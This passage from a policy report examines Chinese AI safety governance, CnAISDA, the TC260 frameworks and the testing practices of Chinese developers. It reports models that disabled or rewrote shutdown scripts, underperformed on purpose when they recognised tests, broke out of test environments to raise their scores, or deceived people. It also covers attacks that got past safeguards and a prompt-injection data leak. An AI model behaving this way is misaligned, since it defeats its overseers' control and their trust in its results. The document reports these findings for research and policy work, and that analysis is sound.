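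The American position also makes it easier for China to support global rules in public. If the United States is going to block the rules, China can win goodwill from other countries without having to apply them to its own developers. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda for the November round included giving more countries a voice. China's public position may be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of the country's intentions than its signature at Bletchley, where the United States also signed.

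Narrow agreements between the two countries are less affected. A warning about an escaped AI agent helps the country that receives it even if neither country has changed its laws. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could also give Chinese regulators a reason to require better tests, if only to have something to show the Americans. Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, wants the dialogue to also cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump might reject such requirements as a new guardrail. Unofficial experts could begin by comparing what leading developers in both countries already do, without either government having to adopt those practices as rules.

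## Did outside efforts change Chinese policy on AI safety?

Joint statements with the United States reveal little about what Chinese officials think, because negotiators on both sides have to accept every word. Texts that officials write for their own system are better evidence, and between 2024 and 2026 these became much more specific about loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons. Outsiders deserve a good share of the credit for one new institution, CnAISDA, but there is little evidence that they caused the other changes.

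### What changed

| Date | Change | Rung on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum calls for a system to supervise AI safety | Official text |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | TC260 publishes three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework | Official text |
| February 2025 | Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA | Public statement |
| April 2025 | Xi speaks about AI risks at a Politburo study session | Public statement, which officials treat as guidance |
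| March 2026 | TC260 sets up a working group on AI safety | Preparation for official texts |
| July 2026 | Xi speaks at WAIC | Public statement, which officials treat as guidance |

Party leaders at the Third Plenum set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" without specifying which risks it should cover. Singer and colleagues note that the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior official in Jiangsu province then went further in *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

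In April 2025, the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

At WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi said governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end of the speech, Xi called on them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. In January, Xi had raised the danger for future technologies in general. The new term matters because Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can also mean politically obedient, secure against hackers or made in China.

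Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's new working group, WG9. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a police research institute and an information security testing centre. At the group's first meeting, Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks. But the six priorities TC260 published in April, which include agents, guardrails and data protection, do not mention loss of control or weapons.

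### How the frameworks' wording developed

The three frameworks are the best record of how official thinking developed. The first already included frontier risks, as Concordia AI noted when the framework came out. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second discussed catastrophic risks in more depth.

Framework 2.0 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern was that models pick up dangerous knowledge in training and that terrorists might then extract it. The framework proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. "Loss of control" here refers to who gets the knowledge, so searching for the phrase alone will overcount warnings about runaway AI.

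Framework 2.0 does deal with runaway AI elsewhere. The first principle in a new appendix is that people should keep the final say at critical stages, and the framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also cites models that broke out of a closed test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The preface describes AI as already showing a trend towards improving itself, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction might exceed human control.

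The same document makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". None of the three frameworks is binding, although TC260 uses them to plan standards. For example, four months after the first framework came out, TC260 released a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out.

### How to test for outside influence

A policy change is more likely to reflect outside influence than coincidence if contact with outsiders came first, the Chinese text borrows their wording or ideas, insiders credit them, and nothing else could explain the change on its own.

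Timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because Western and Chinese scientists have met regularly since 2023, so almost any recent change came after contact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that outsiders influenced a text. If contact comes first in every case with influence and in 90% of cases without it, then learning that it came first raises the chance only to about 53%. Drafters rarely credit outsiders, but when they do, it is much stronger evidence. If they do so in 20% of cases with influence and 2% of cases without it, one such statement raises the chance from 50% to about 91%.

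Outsiders can also influence Chinese policy without trying to. For example, a Chinese committee may learn from a test that an American company published for its own reasons. A funder trying to change Chinese policy cannot take credit for that influence.

### How China got its own safety institute

CnAISDA is the best-documented case because Singer and colleagues studied it using interviews as well as documents. Singer organises Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts, and Guest co-wrote the handbook on such dialogues. Both have reason to think well of this kind of contact, so their more sceptical findings deserve extra weight.

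The main people behind CnAISDA were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, so the founders did not need foreigners to alert them to the problem. But in 2023 the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and the first IDAIS statement gave these concerns international backing.

At the Bletchley summit that November, Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace the international origins of China's counterpart back to this summit. Zeng then joined the expert advisory panel of Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety, and Zhang Ya-Qin became a senior adviser. With the British and American institutes in place, the Chinese advocates had something concrete to ask for.

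The first public sign of a Chinese institute came at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers on a panel responded enthusiastically to the idea after comments by Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*. A month later, the Third Plenum made AI safety an official goal, though not necessarily with an institute in mind.

Several groups then seemed to compete for the role. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented the network as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

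CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. By then ten jurisdictions had safety institutes. Canada, France and India had built theirs as networks of existing organisations. China did the same, so the government didn't have to choose between Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and the others.

CnAISDA's founders borrowed openly from abroad. In the launch document, they noted that other countries had set up institutes for evaluation, research and standard-setting, largely the British institute's three tasks. They also called for scientific agreement on "red lines", the term the IDAIS signatories had used in Beijing, and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause catastrophe. Fu Ying described CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*.

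CnAISDA does much less than the British institute it was modelled on, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. It did not test frontier models, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English, and its listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

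CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues think its founders are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but conclude that official backing for it "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation".

Without the Bletchley summit, China would probably not have created this body in this form. China's wish for standing abroad is its own motive, which would usually count against outside influence. Here it is evidence for outside influence, because China could want a place among the foreign safety institutes only once they existed.

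Most of the credit therefore belongs to the British government, which invited China and founded an institute that others could copy. Private organisations played a smaller part, for example through the extinction statement, which helped make the subject respectable in China. The IDAIS meetings brought some of the founders together with foreign colleagues, but the founders already had strong international connections.

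It is less clear whether CnAISDA has changed anything inside China. Singer and colleagues suggested that Xi's remarks of April 2025 might reflect its founders' influence. But the remarks came only two months after the launch, and Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that day, had not signed any of the IDAIS statements published by then. Singer and colleagues proposed a better test: whether China's leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025 and follow up with concrete commitments. Premier Li Qiang did say there, according to Concordia AI, that humanity should always control AI, but no binding duty on frontier developers followed.

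### Where the other texts got their ideas

Chinese officials voiced concern about loss of control before the scientists' dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". MIRI quotes the ambassador as adding that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative that October, a few weeks before Bletchley, and TC260 wrote its first framework to implement the initiative. Western warnings such as the extinction statement came before both the speech and the initiative, so foreign writing may have influenced them, but the dialogues could not have.

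Framework 3.0 borrows most clearly from Xi. In the preface, the drafters reuse lines from his WAIC speech and promise to answer the four questions he asked there. In the principle on loss of control, they repeat his call in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Most of that list had already appeared in the Politburo readout of April 2025. Whoever suggested the list to the leadership probably influenced Framework 3.0 more than anyone who approached TC260 later, but there is no public record of who that was.

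Foreigners probably had more influence on the examples of misbehaving models. TC260 does not name its sources, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published reports of models that deceived people, pretended to share human values or evaded oversight. If the drafters relied on this research, it gave them evidence that Chinese developers had not yet supplied. But the American companies would have published it whether or not anyone was trying to influence China.

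Insiders have given foreigners only vague credit. A Chinese expert named Hong told China Daily that Framework 2.0 brings the country closer to international norms, and cited "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good", neither of which is mainly about catastrophic risk. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two Chinese research bodies that worked on the third version, and otherwise mentions only unnamed institutes and companies.

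Sheehan and Singer think that Framework 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting to present it at the UN meetings the following week, and the first version had quickly led to Chinese standards. If they are right, a wish to impress foreigners explains the frameworks less well than it explains CnAISDA, and the drafters' concern is more likely to be sincere. This still doesn't show where that concern came from.

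The new working group has closer personal links to outside efforts. Zhou's laboratory was a partner for the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai and wrote a safety framework with Concordia AI. One of the vice-chairs, CAICT's Wei Kai, signed the Shanghai statement. Zhou has also proposed that countries find ways to recognise each other's safety tests, which foreign advocates would welcome. But Zhou and Wei lead two of the most important AI institutions in China, so TC260 had good reason to choose them regardless of their foreign contacts.

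In one case a foreigner certainly helped to write a report, but the report is only expert advice. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led it for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. They and about 40 other experts proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting the release of a dangerous model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the report could shape the regulator's views, but notes that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

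### Causes that need no outsider

The Party has its own reasons to fear uncontrollable AI. Sheehan and Singer describe the danger from the Party's point of view as AI escaping human "and therefore the party's" control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) reports that AI safety was getting more attention in China's national security planning early that year. But the Party wanted controllable technology long before 2024, so that alone cannot explain why officials began writing about self-improving models and disabled shutdown scripts when they did.

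China's growing AI capabilities explain the timing better. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in DigiChina's forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind. As those models approach the frontier, a failure could happen in China first. The dates fit this explanation. The Politburo session took place three months after DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 at the time of Xi's speech in Shanghai.

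Lu also thinks better models give China more reason to seek standing abroad, because a country that wants to lead on AI has to address other countries' fears. An arms control white paper from November 2025 supports this idea. It was apparently the first central government policy document to highlight the risks of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and it mentioned a workshop on the subject that China had hosted with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention AI, and Concordia AI suspects the drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to the workshop.

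Incidents can also prompt government bodies to act, usually faster and in greater numbers than dialogues between scientists do. Early in 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, and in March the computer emergency response centre explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The state security ministry published a safety manual for users, which received more than a million views on one social network.

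TC260 announced its working group during the same weeks. Setting up a national working group probably takes longer than that, so OpenClaw more likely sped up the group's work than led to its creation. Most concerns about the agent involved leaks and malicious plug-ins, which helps explain why the group's priorities include agents but not loss of control.

Foreign incidents had an effect too. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* linked Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to the return of AI safety to the US-China agenda. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that by October, AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Framework 3.0 describes the same kind of behaviour. Chinese officials could learn about such events from the news, without help from a foundation.

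Together these causes could explain Xi's speeches and most of the frameworks' development. They don't explain the details as well, such as why TC260 treats a model's poor performance on a test as a possible sign of deception. To include that, someone had to know the technical research, much of which came from abroad.

### Is loss of control a priority?

China's official texts now cover more risks, but officials do not treat all of those risks as urgent. In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control and self-aware AI "medium-low" because the harm would be very great but was unlikely to happen soon. It rated leaks of personal data by chatbots in some industries higher, at "medium". The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

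Only four months earlier, Wei Kai and another CAICT employee had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, which was mainly about loss of control. CAICT's own report also noted that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on obedience to domestic laws and values. CAICT's experts had plenty of exposure to foreign concerns, but the institution set different priorities.

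CAICT may have changed its approach since then. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the rest.

TC260's work shows a similar gap between broad frameworks and narrower practical documents. Its 90-page report on AI agents deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report also recommends ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, issued a week after Framework 2.0, do not explicitly address frontier risks.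 The omission matters because "emergency response" is one of the phrases that make the leaders' speeches sound serious.

China has also not imposed binding duties on developers to prevent loss of control. It added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause creates no new obligations for developers. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. Zhou cites leading scientists' warnings about superintelligence, so foreign ideas may well have influenced the proposal. But Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

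After Framework 2.0 came out, Geopolitechs observed that many academic debates on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. If Chinese professors have trouble influencing policy, foreigners who rely on them to pass on ideas will have even more trouble.

### A hopeful reading and its critics

MIRI's memo on China, updated on 13 October 2026, is the best-known hopeful reading. It argues that Chinese officials have repeatedly shown since at least 2017 that they want to help govern AI internationally. Besides Framework 3.0 and Xi's line on loss of control, it cites warnings by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos and by several Chinese scientists.

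Some of these signals are much stronger than others. Framework 3.0 is valuable evidence because Chinese standards bodies use TC260's frameworks to plan their work. Speeches at Davos and the UN are weaker evidence because they are easy to make and meant for foreign audiences. The memo also quotes Yao, Xue and Zeng, who have worked with Western scientists for years. Their statements show what China's advocates of AI safety believe, but aren't independent evidence of what the government believes.

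The memo omits contrary evidence. In the speech where Xi warned about loss of control, he also encouraged open-source AI and criticised countries for "overstretching the national security concept". MIRI updated the memo in October but did not mention that the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering in September.

Some evidence supports scepticism about outside influence. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". SCSP notes that neither country agreed to slow anything down at the Washington summit. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but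 governable. Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their findings can both be true. MIRI's evidence shows that Chinese leaders are willing to discuss loss of control and want international rules, while the sceptics' evidence shows that they are not willing to slow down. Official texts are consistent with both findings, since they call for human control but make innovation the first priority. The sceptics are right that nothing in the memo shows China giving anything up for safety, but MIRI is right that Chinese officials now describe the problem in terms that foreign negotiators could use.

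The memo cannot show whether outsiders made a difference, and it does not claim to. Even if China is as willing to cooperate as MIRI believes, its reasons could be entirely domestic.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below are judgements about how well public evidence supports the claim that outsiders influenced Chinese policy. Chinese officials rarely explain where their ideas came from, so outsiders may have had an effect even where the grade is low.

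| Change | Did contact come first? | Borrowed wording or ideas | Credit from insiders | Could other causes suffice? | Evidence for outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Yes | None in the decision, though the official study guide cites foreign safety summits | None for any particular effort | Probably | Weak |
| Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | Yes, but official concern is older than the dialogues | General concepts | One expert mentions international norms | Probably | Weak |
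| Founding of CnAISDA, 2025 | Yes | Yes, openly | Fu Ying calls it China's equivalent of the foreign institutes | No, because it needed foreign institutes to copy and join | Strong for Bletchley and the foreign institutes, moderate for private efforts |
| Politburo remarks, April 2025 | Yes | None visible | None | Yes | Very weak |
| TC260 working group, 2026 | Yes, for the chair and one vice-chair | Not in its published priorities | None | Yes | Weak |
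| Xi's WAIC speech, July 2026 | Yes | "Loss of control", a common term abroad | None | Yes | Weak |
| Framework 3.0 | Yes | Probably foreign research, and certainly Xi's speech | None | For the timing, but less so for the technical details | Moderate for published research, weak for dialogues and grants |

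## Have Chinese AI developers changed their safety practices?

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to prevent a loss of control, so companies largely decide for themselves what to do about it. In the second half of 2026, several became more careful. Z.ai had security specialists examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights, Tencent limited what its Hy4 model learned about hacking, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its flagship model for dangerous abilities. These are changes in company practice, the fourth rung on the ladder of outcomes, for which evidence had been scarce. It is harder to show that anyone outside the companies caused them.

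### What a company could change

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and publish the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American testing organisation METR, explains that leading companies design these tests to bring out everything a model can do, and usually run them during training, before release and afterwards.

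A developer can also build safeguards into a model, such as by training it to refuse dangerous requests, or add separate programs, often called guardrails, that screen questions and answers. People who download an open-weight model can often remove both kinds of safeguard, so the decision to publish the weights matters most. A company can set conditions for publishing in advance, such as a test score above which it will keep the model on its own servers.

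A frontier safety framework is a document that typically sets out how a company assesses risks, which levels of ability or risk call for action, when the company will pause, and who decides, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published one by late 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

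### Where the leading companies stand

In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-minus and DeepSeek an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's C-plus, and xAI and the French company Mistral also failed. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and none had published a safety framework. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation and not the companies' own leadership on safety. They described leaving the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". This was not only a Western judgement, since one of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

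The table adds what companies did after the index closed. Moonshot and Tencent were not among the nine.

| Developer | Testing and disclosure | Safeguards and release | Own published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Paid for an outside test of V4 Pro, published after release | August version much safer than April's, but attackers can get round its safeguards | None in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | More open than its Chinese peers | Released GLM-5.3 in stages | None in July 2026; co-wrote general guidance in November |
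| Alibaba | Disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave | Safety work by both the Qwen team and the company's security team | None in July 2026 |
| Tencent | Two outside firms tested Hy4 before release | Limited training data on hacking | Not graded |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Steps to curb hacking with Kimi, reported in October 2026 | Not graded |

Concordia AI also reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. A department or team is weaker evidence than a changed release, because it may have no power to delay a product.

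Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer accepting a delay for safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai, citing the danger of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders a head start, but the weights are now public, and GLM-5.3 is the model Lee used to turn security fixes into working attacks on Firefox.

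When Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, it said it had restricted the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to reduce misuse in harmful biological research. Tencent planned to publish the weights within days, along with system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits (Tencent, 2026).

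Filtering training data suits open models well. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, because an attacker cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Filtering also makes models more resistant to later retraining and does not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

Tencent could have got the idea from several sources. Western researchers had published on it, TC260 had recommended keeping sensitive material out of training data in 2025, and the IDAIS scientists had recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge in April 2026. Tencent has not said whether it followed any of these.

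### What outside testers found in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek agreed to unusually independent terms for a safety assessment of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. V4 Pro was less dangerous than the most capable open and closed models in all five areas tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

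The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory problems. When testers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

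V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia advised caution about its result, because V4 Pro often recognised that it was taking a shutdown test. Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found similar behaviour in V4.1 Flash, a newer and smaller DeepSeek model. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that this model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun attributed this behaviour to the model's drive to finish its task, which fits the large difference one instruction made.

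The DeepSeek assessment has two larger limitations. First, Concordia tested the model only through its online interface, so its results don't show what a skilled team could get out of the model by retraining the weights. In the same month as the assessment, its co-author Brian Tse recommended with Z.ai that developers treat such retraining tests as necessary before any open release. Second, the assessment came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek published this version on 13 August, according to Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, and Concordia's report appeared in late November. By contrast, the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI tested Tencent's Hy4 before its release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

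### The promises of December 2024

Chinese companies had promised outside oversight two years earlier. On 24 December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI lists six pledges:

- to give resources to dedicated safety teams
- to test models rigorously, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour
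- to protect data
- to secure software and hardware
- to be more transparent and enable outside oversight
- to do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

A company could keep all six commitments and still release a dangerous model, because none of them sets a level of risk that would stop a release. The international commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 put more emphasis on such thresholds. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was one of three Chinese companies that signed them. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute checked more than a year later.

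CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, followed up on the Chinese pledges. It asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025 and encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models for Chinese developers. But CAICT wanted the answers to compile good practice, not to check whether each company had kept its pledges.

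CAICT's own tests offer a partial check. Seven months after promising rigorous testing, three of the signatories, all leading Chinese developers, still had models that helped amateurs write malware. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 of their open coding models. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated nine of the 15 models medium risk and two high risk. Concordia AI reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced attacks on their safeguards.

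### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. It is separate from TC260's governance frameworks and is the most detailed Chinese equivalent of the risk frameworks Western developers publish. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing a model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process.

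The framework uses two kinds of threshold. "Red lines" are outcomes that its drafters consider unacceptable, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that a model is approaching one. The second version sets red lines for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. To judge how close a model is, developers consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

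| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard precautions and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and restrict who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development or release |

Much of the Shanghai framework resembles earlier Western frameworks, in which certain dangerous abilities also trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. It also uses the term "red lines", which the IDAIS scientists adopted in Beijing in 2024. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI write frameworks for their own models, while the Shanghai framework is a template that other companies may use or ignore.

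Z.ai is the first leading commercial developer known to have built on it. In November 2026, three of its employees and five people from Concordia AI published the companion for open-weight models, which describes the GLM-5.3 release. The companion keeps the red and yellow lines but applies them more strictly. In the yellow zone, a company with a closed model can check users' identities and block suspicious requests, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. They also add a fourth consideration, how well society could withstand the harm.

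The companion has weaknesses. It sets no numerical cut-offs and acknowledges that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. It leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. This is debatable, because a company can withdraw a misbehaving model from its own servers but not from other people's. The document also makes recommendations without committing Z.ai to follow them.

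### What the laboratory's own tests found

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to leading models in seven areas, including self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without human control. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the same for biology and chemistry. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception.

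In a separate hacking study, researchers from the laboratory and two other institutions tested seven leading models. The models managed some simple tasks with a single flaw to exploit, but did much worse on networks of several computers, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. In February 2026 the laboratory's updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method in which attacking and defending systems work together to repair flaws. It also examined deception in models after the researchers contaminated 1% to 5% of their training data.

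These tests go out of date quickly. Within about a year of the reassuring conclusion on hacking, GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Firefox. A developer that relies on last year's evaluation could put its new model in the wrong zone.

### What Concordia AI's platform measures

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests American and Chinese models, and repeats its tests as new models appear. It measures both what a model can do and how well it refuses dangerous requests. A model gets a high risk index if it is capable, for example in virology, but refuses few dangerous requests.

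*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the platform's first results. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low. In hacking, those for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose early and then fell. The platform cannot have caused that improvement, because it had not yet published anything.

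Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk-monitoring platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. An index can rise because models have become more capable, safeguards have not kept up, or the testers have changed the tests, so a rise that coincides with a new version should be interpreted cautiously. Crossing a benchmark threshold is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it does not prove that the model could cause a catastrophe, and no Chinese rule requires the developer to respond. The platform relies on publicity to influence developers, which works only if a company minds being ranked as the riskiest.

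### What moves the companies

Regulators have the most influence over Chinese developers' safety practices. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC in 2026 for Asia Society, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and already consider the rules burdensome. They would probably run whatever tests the Cyberspace Administration demanded. But regulators still concentrate on content. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found sensitive categories in 6% of its reasoning and called this a new kind of content security risk.

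Officials could also restrict powerful models for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophic risk. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts a July 2026 Reuters report that they were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. By late October China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI judged that these would not end open-weight releases. If Beijing later keeps a model's weights in China to protect a national asset, foreign advocates should not count that as a success for safety.

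Competition discourages lengthy testing, because publishing weights attracts users and every week of testing gives a rival the chance to publish first. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that state support had played a substantial part in the success of open models but might not continue.

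Developers can also argue from competition that releasing a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already free to download. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for models that only match what is cheaply available. But each developer can then use the previous developer's release to justify its own. Suppose, hypothetically, that six companies in turn release models that are each 10% more dangerous than the one before. Each step looks small, but the last model is 77% more dangerous than the one available before the six releases. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

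Foreign customers matter more to Chinese laboratories each year, because Chinese consumers and businesses pay little for text models and a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. According to Maxwell, the Trump administration is considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. A company that had to disclose this use would have a reason to ask for the model's test results. The requirements would have less effect on people who download the weights without paying the developer.

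Chinese developers also watch their American rivals. Early in 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for unrestricted release, and Z.ai's staged release that August followed a similar logic. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model neared a dangerous level. Chinese executives can fairly object to promising more than these companies do.

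Staff at Chinese AI developers do have convictions about safety, but these have been slow to show in company practice. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the IDAIS statement on red lines in March 2024, nearly two and a half years before the company's staged release. Graylin found that loss of control was still largely absent from laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

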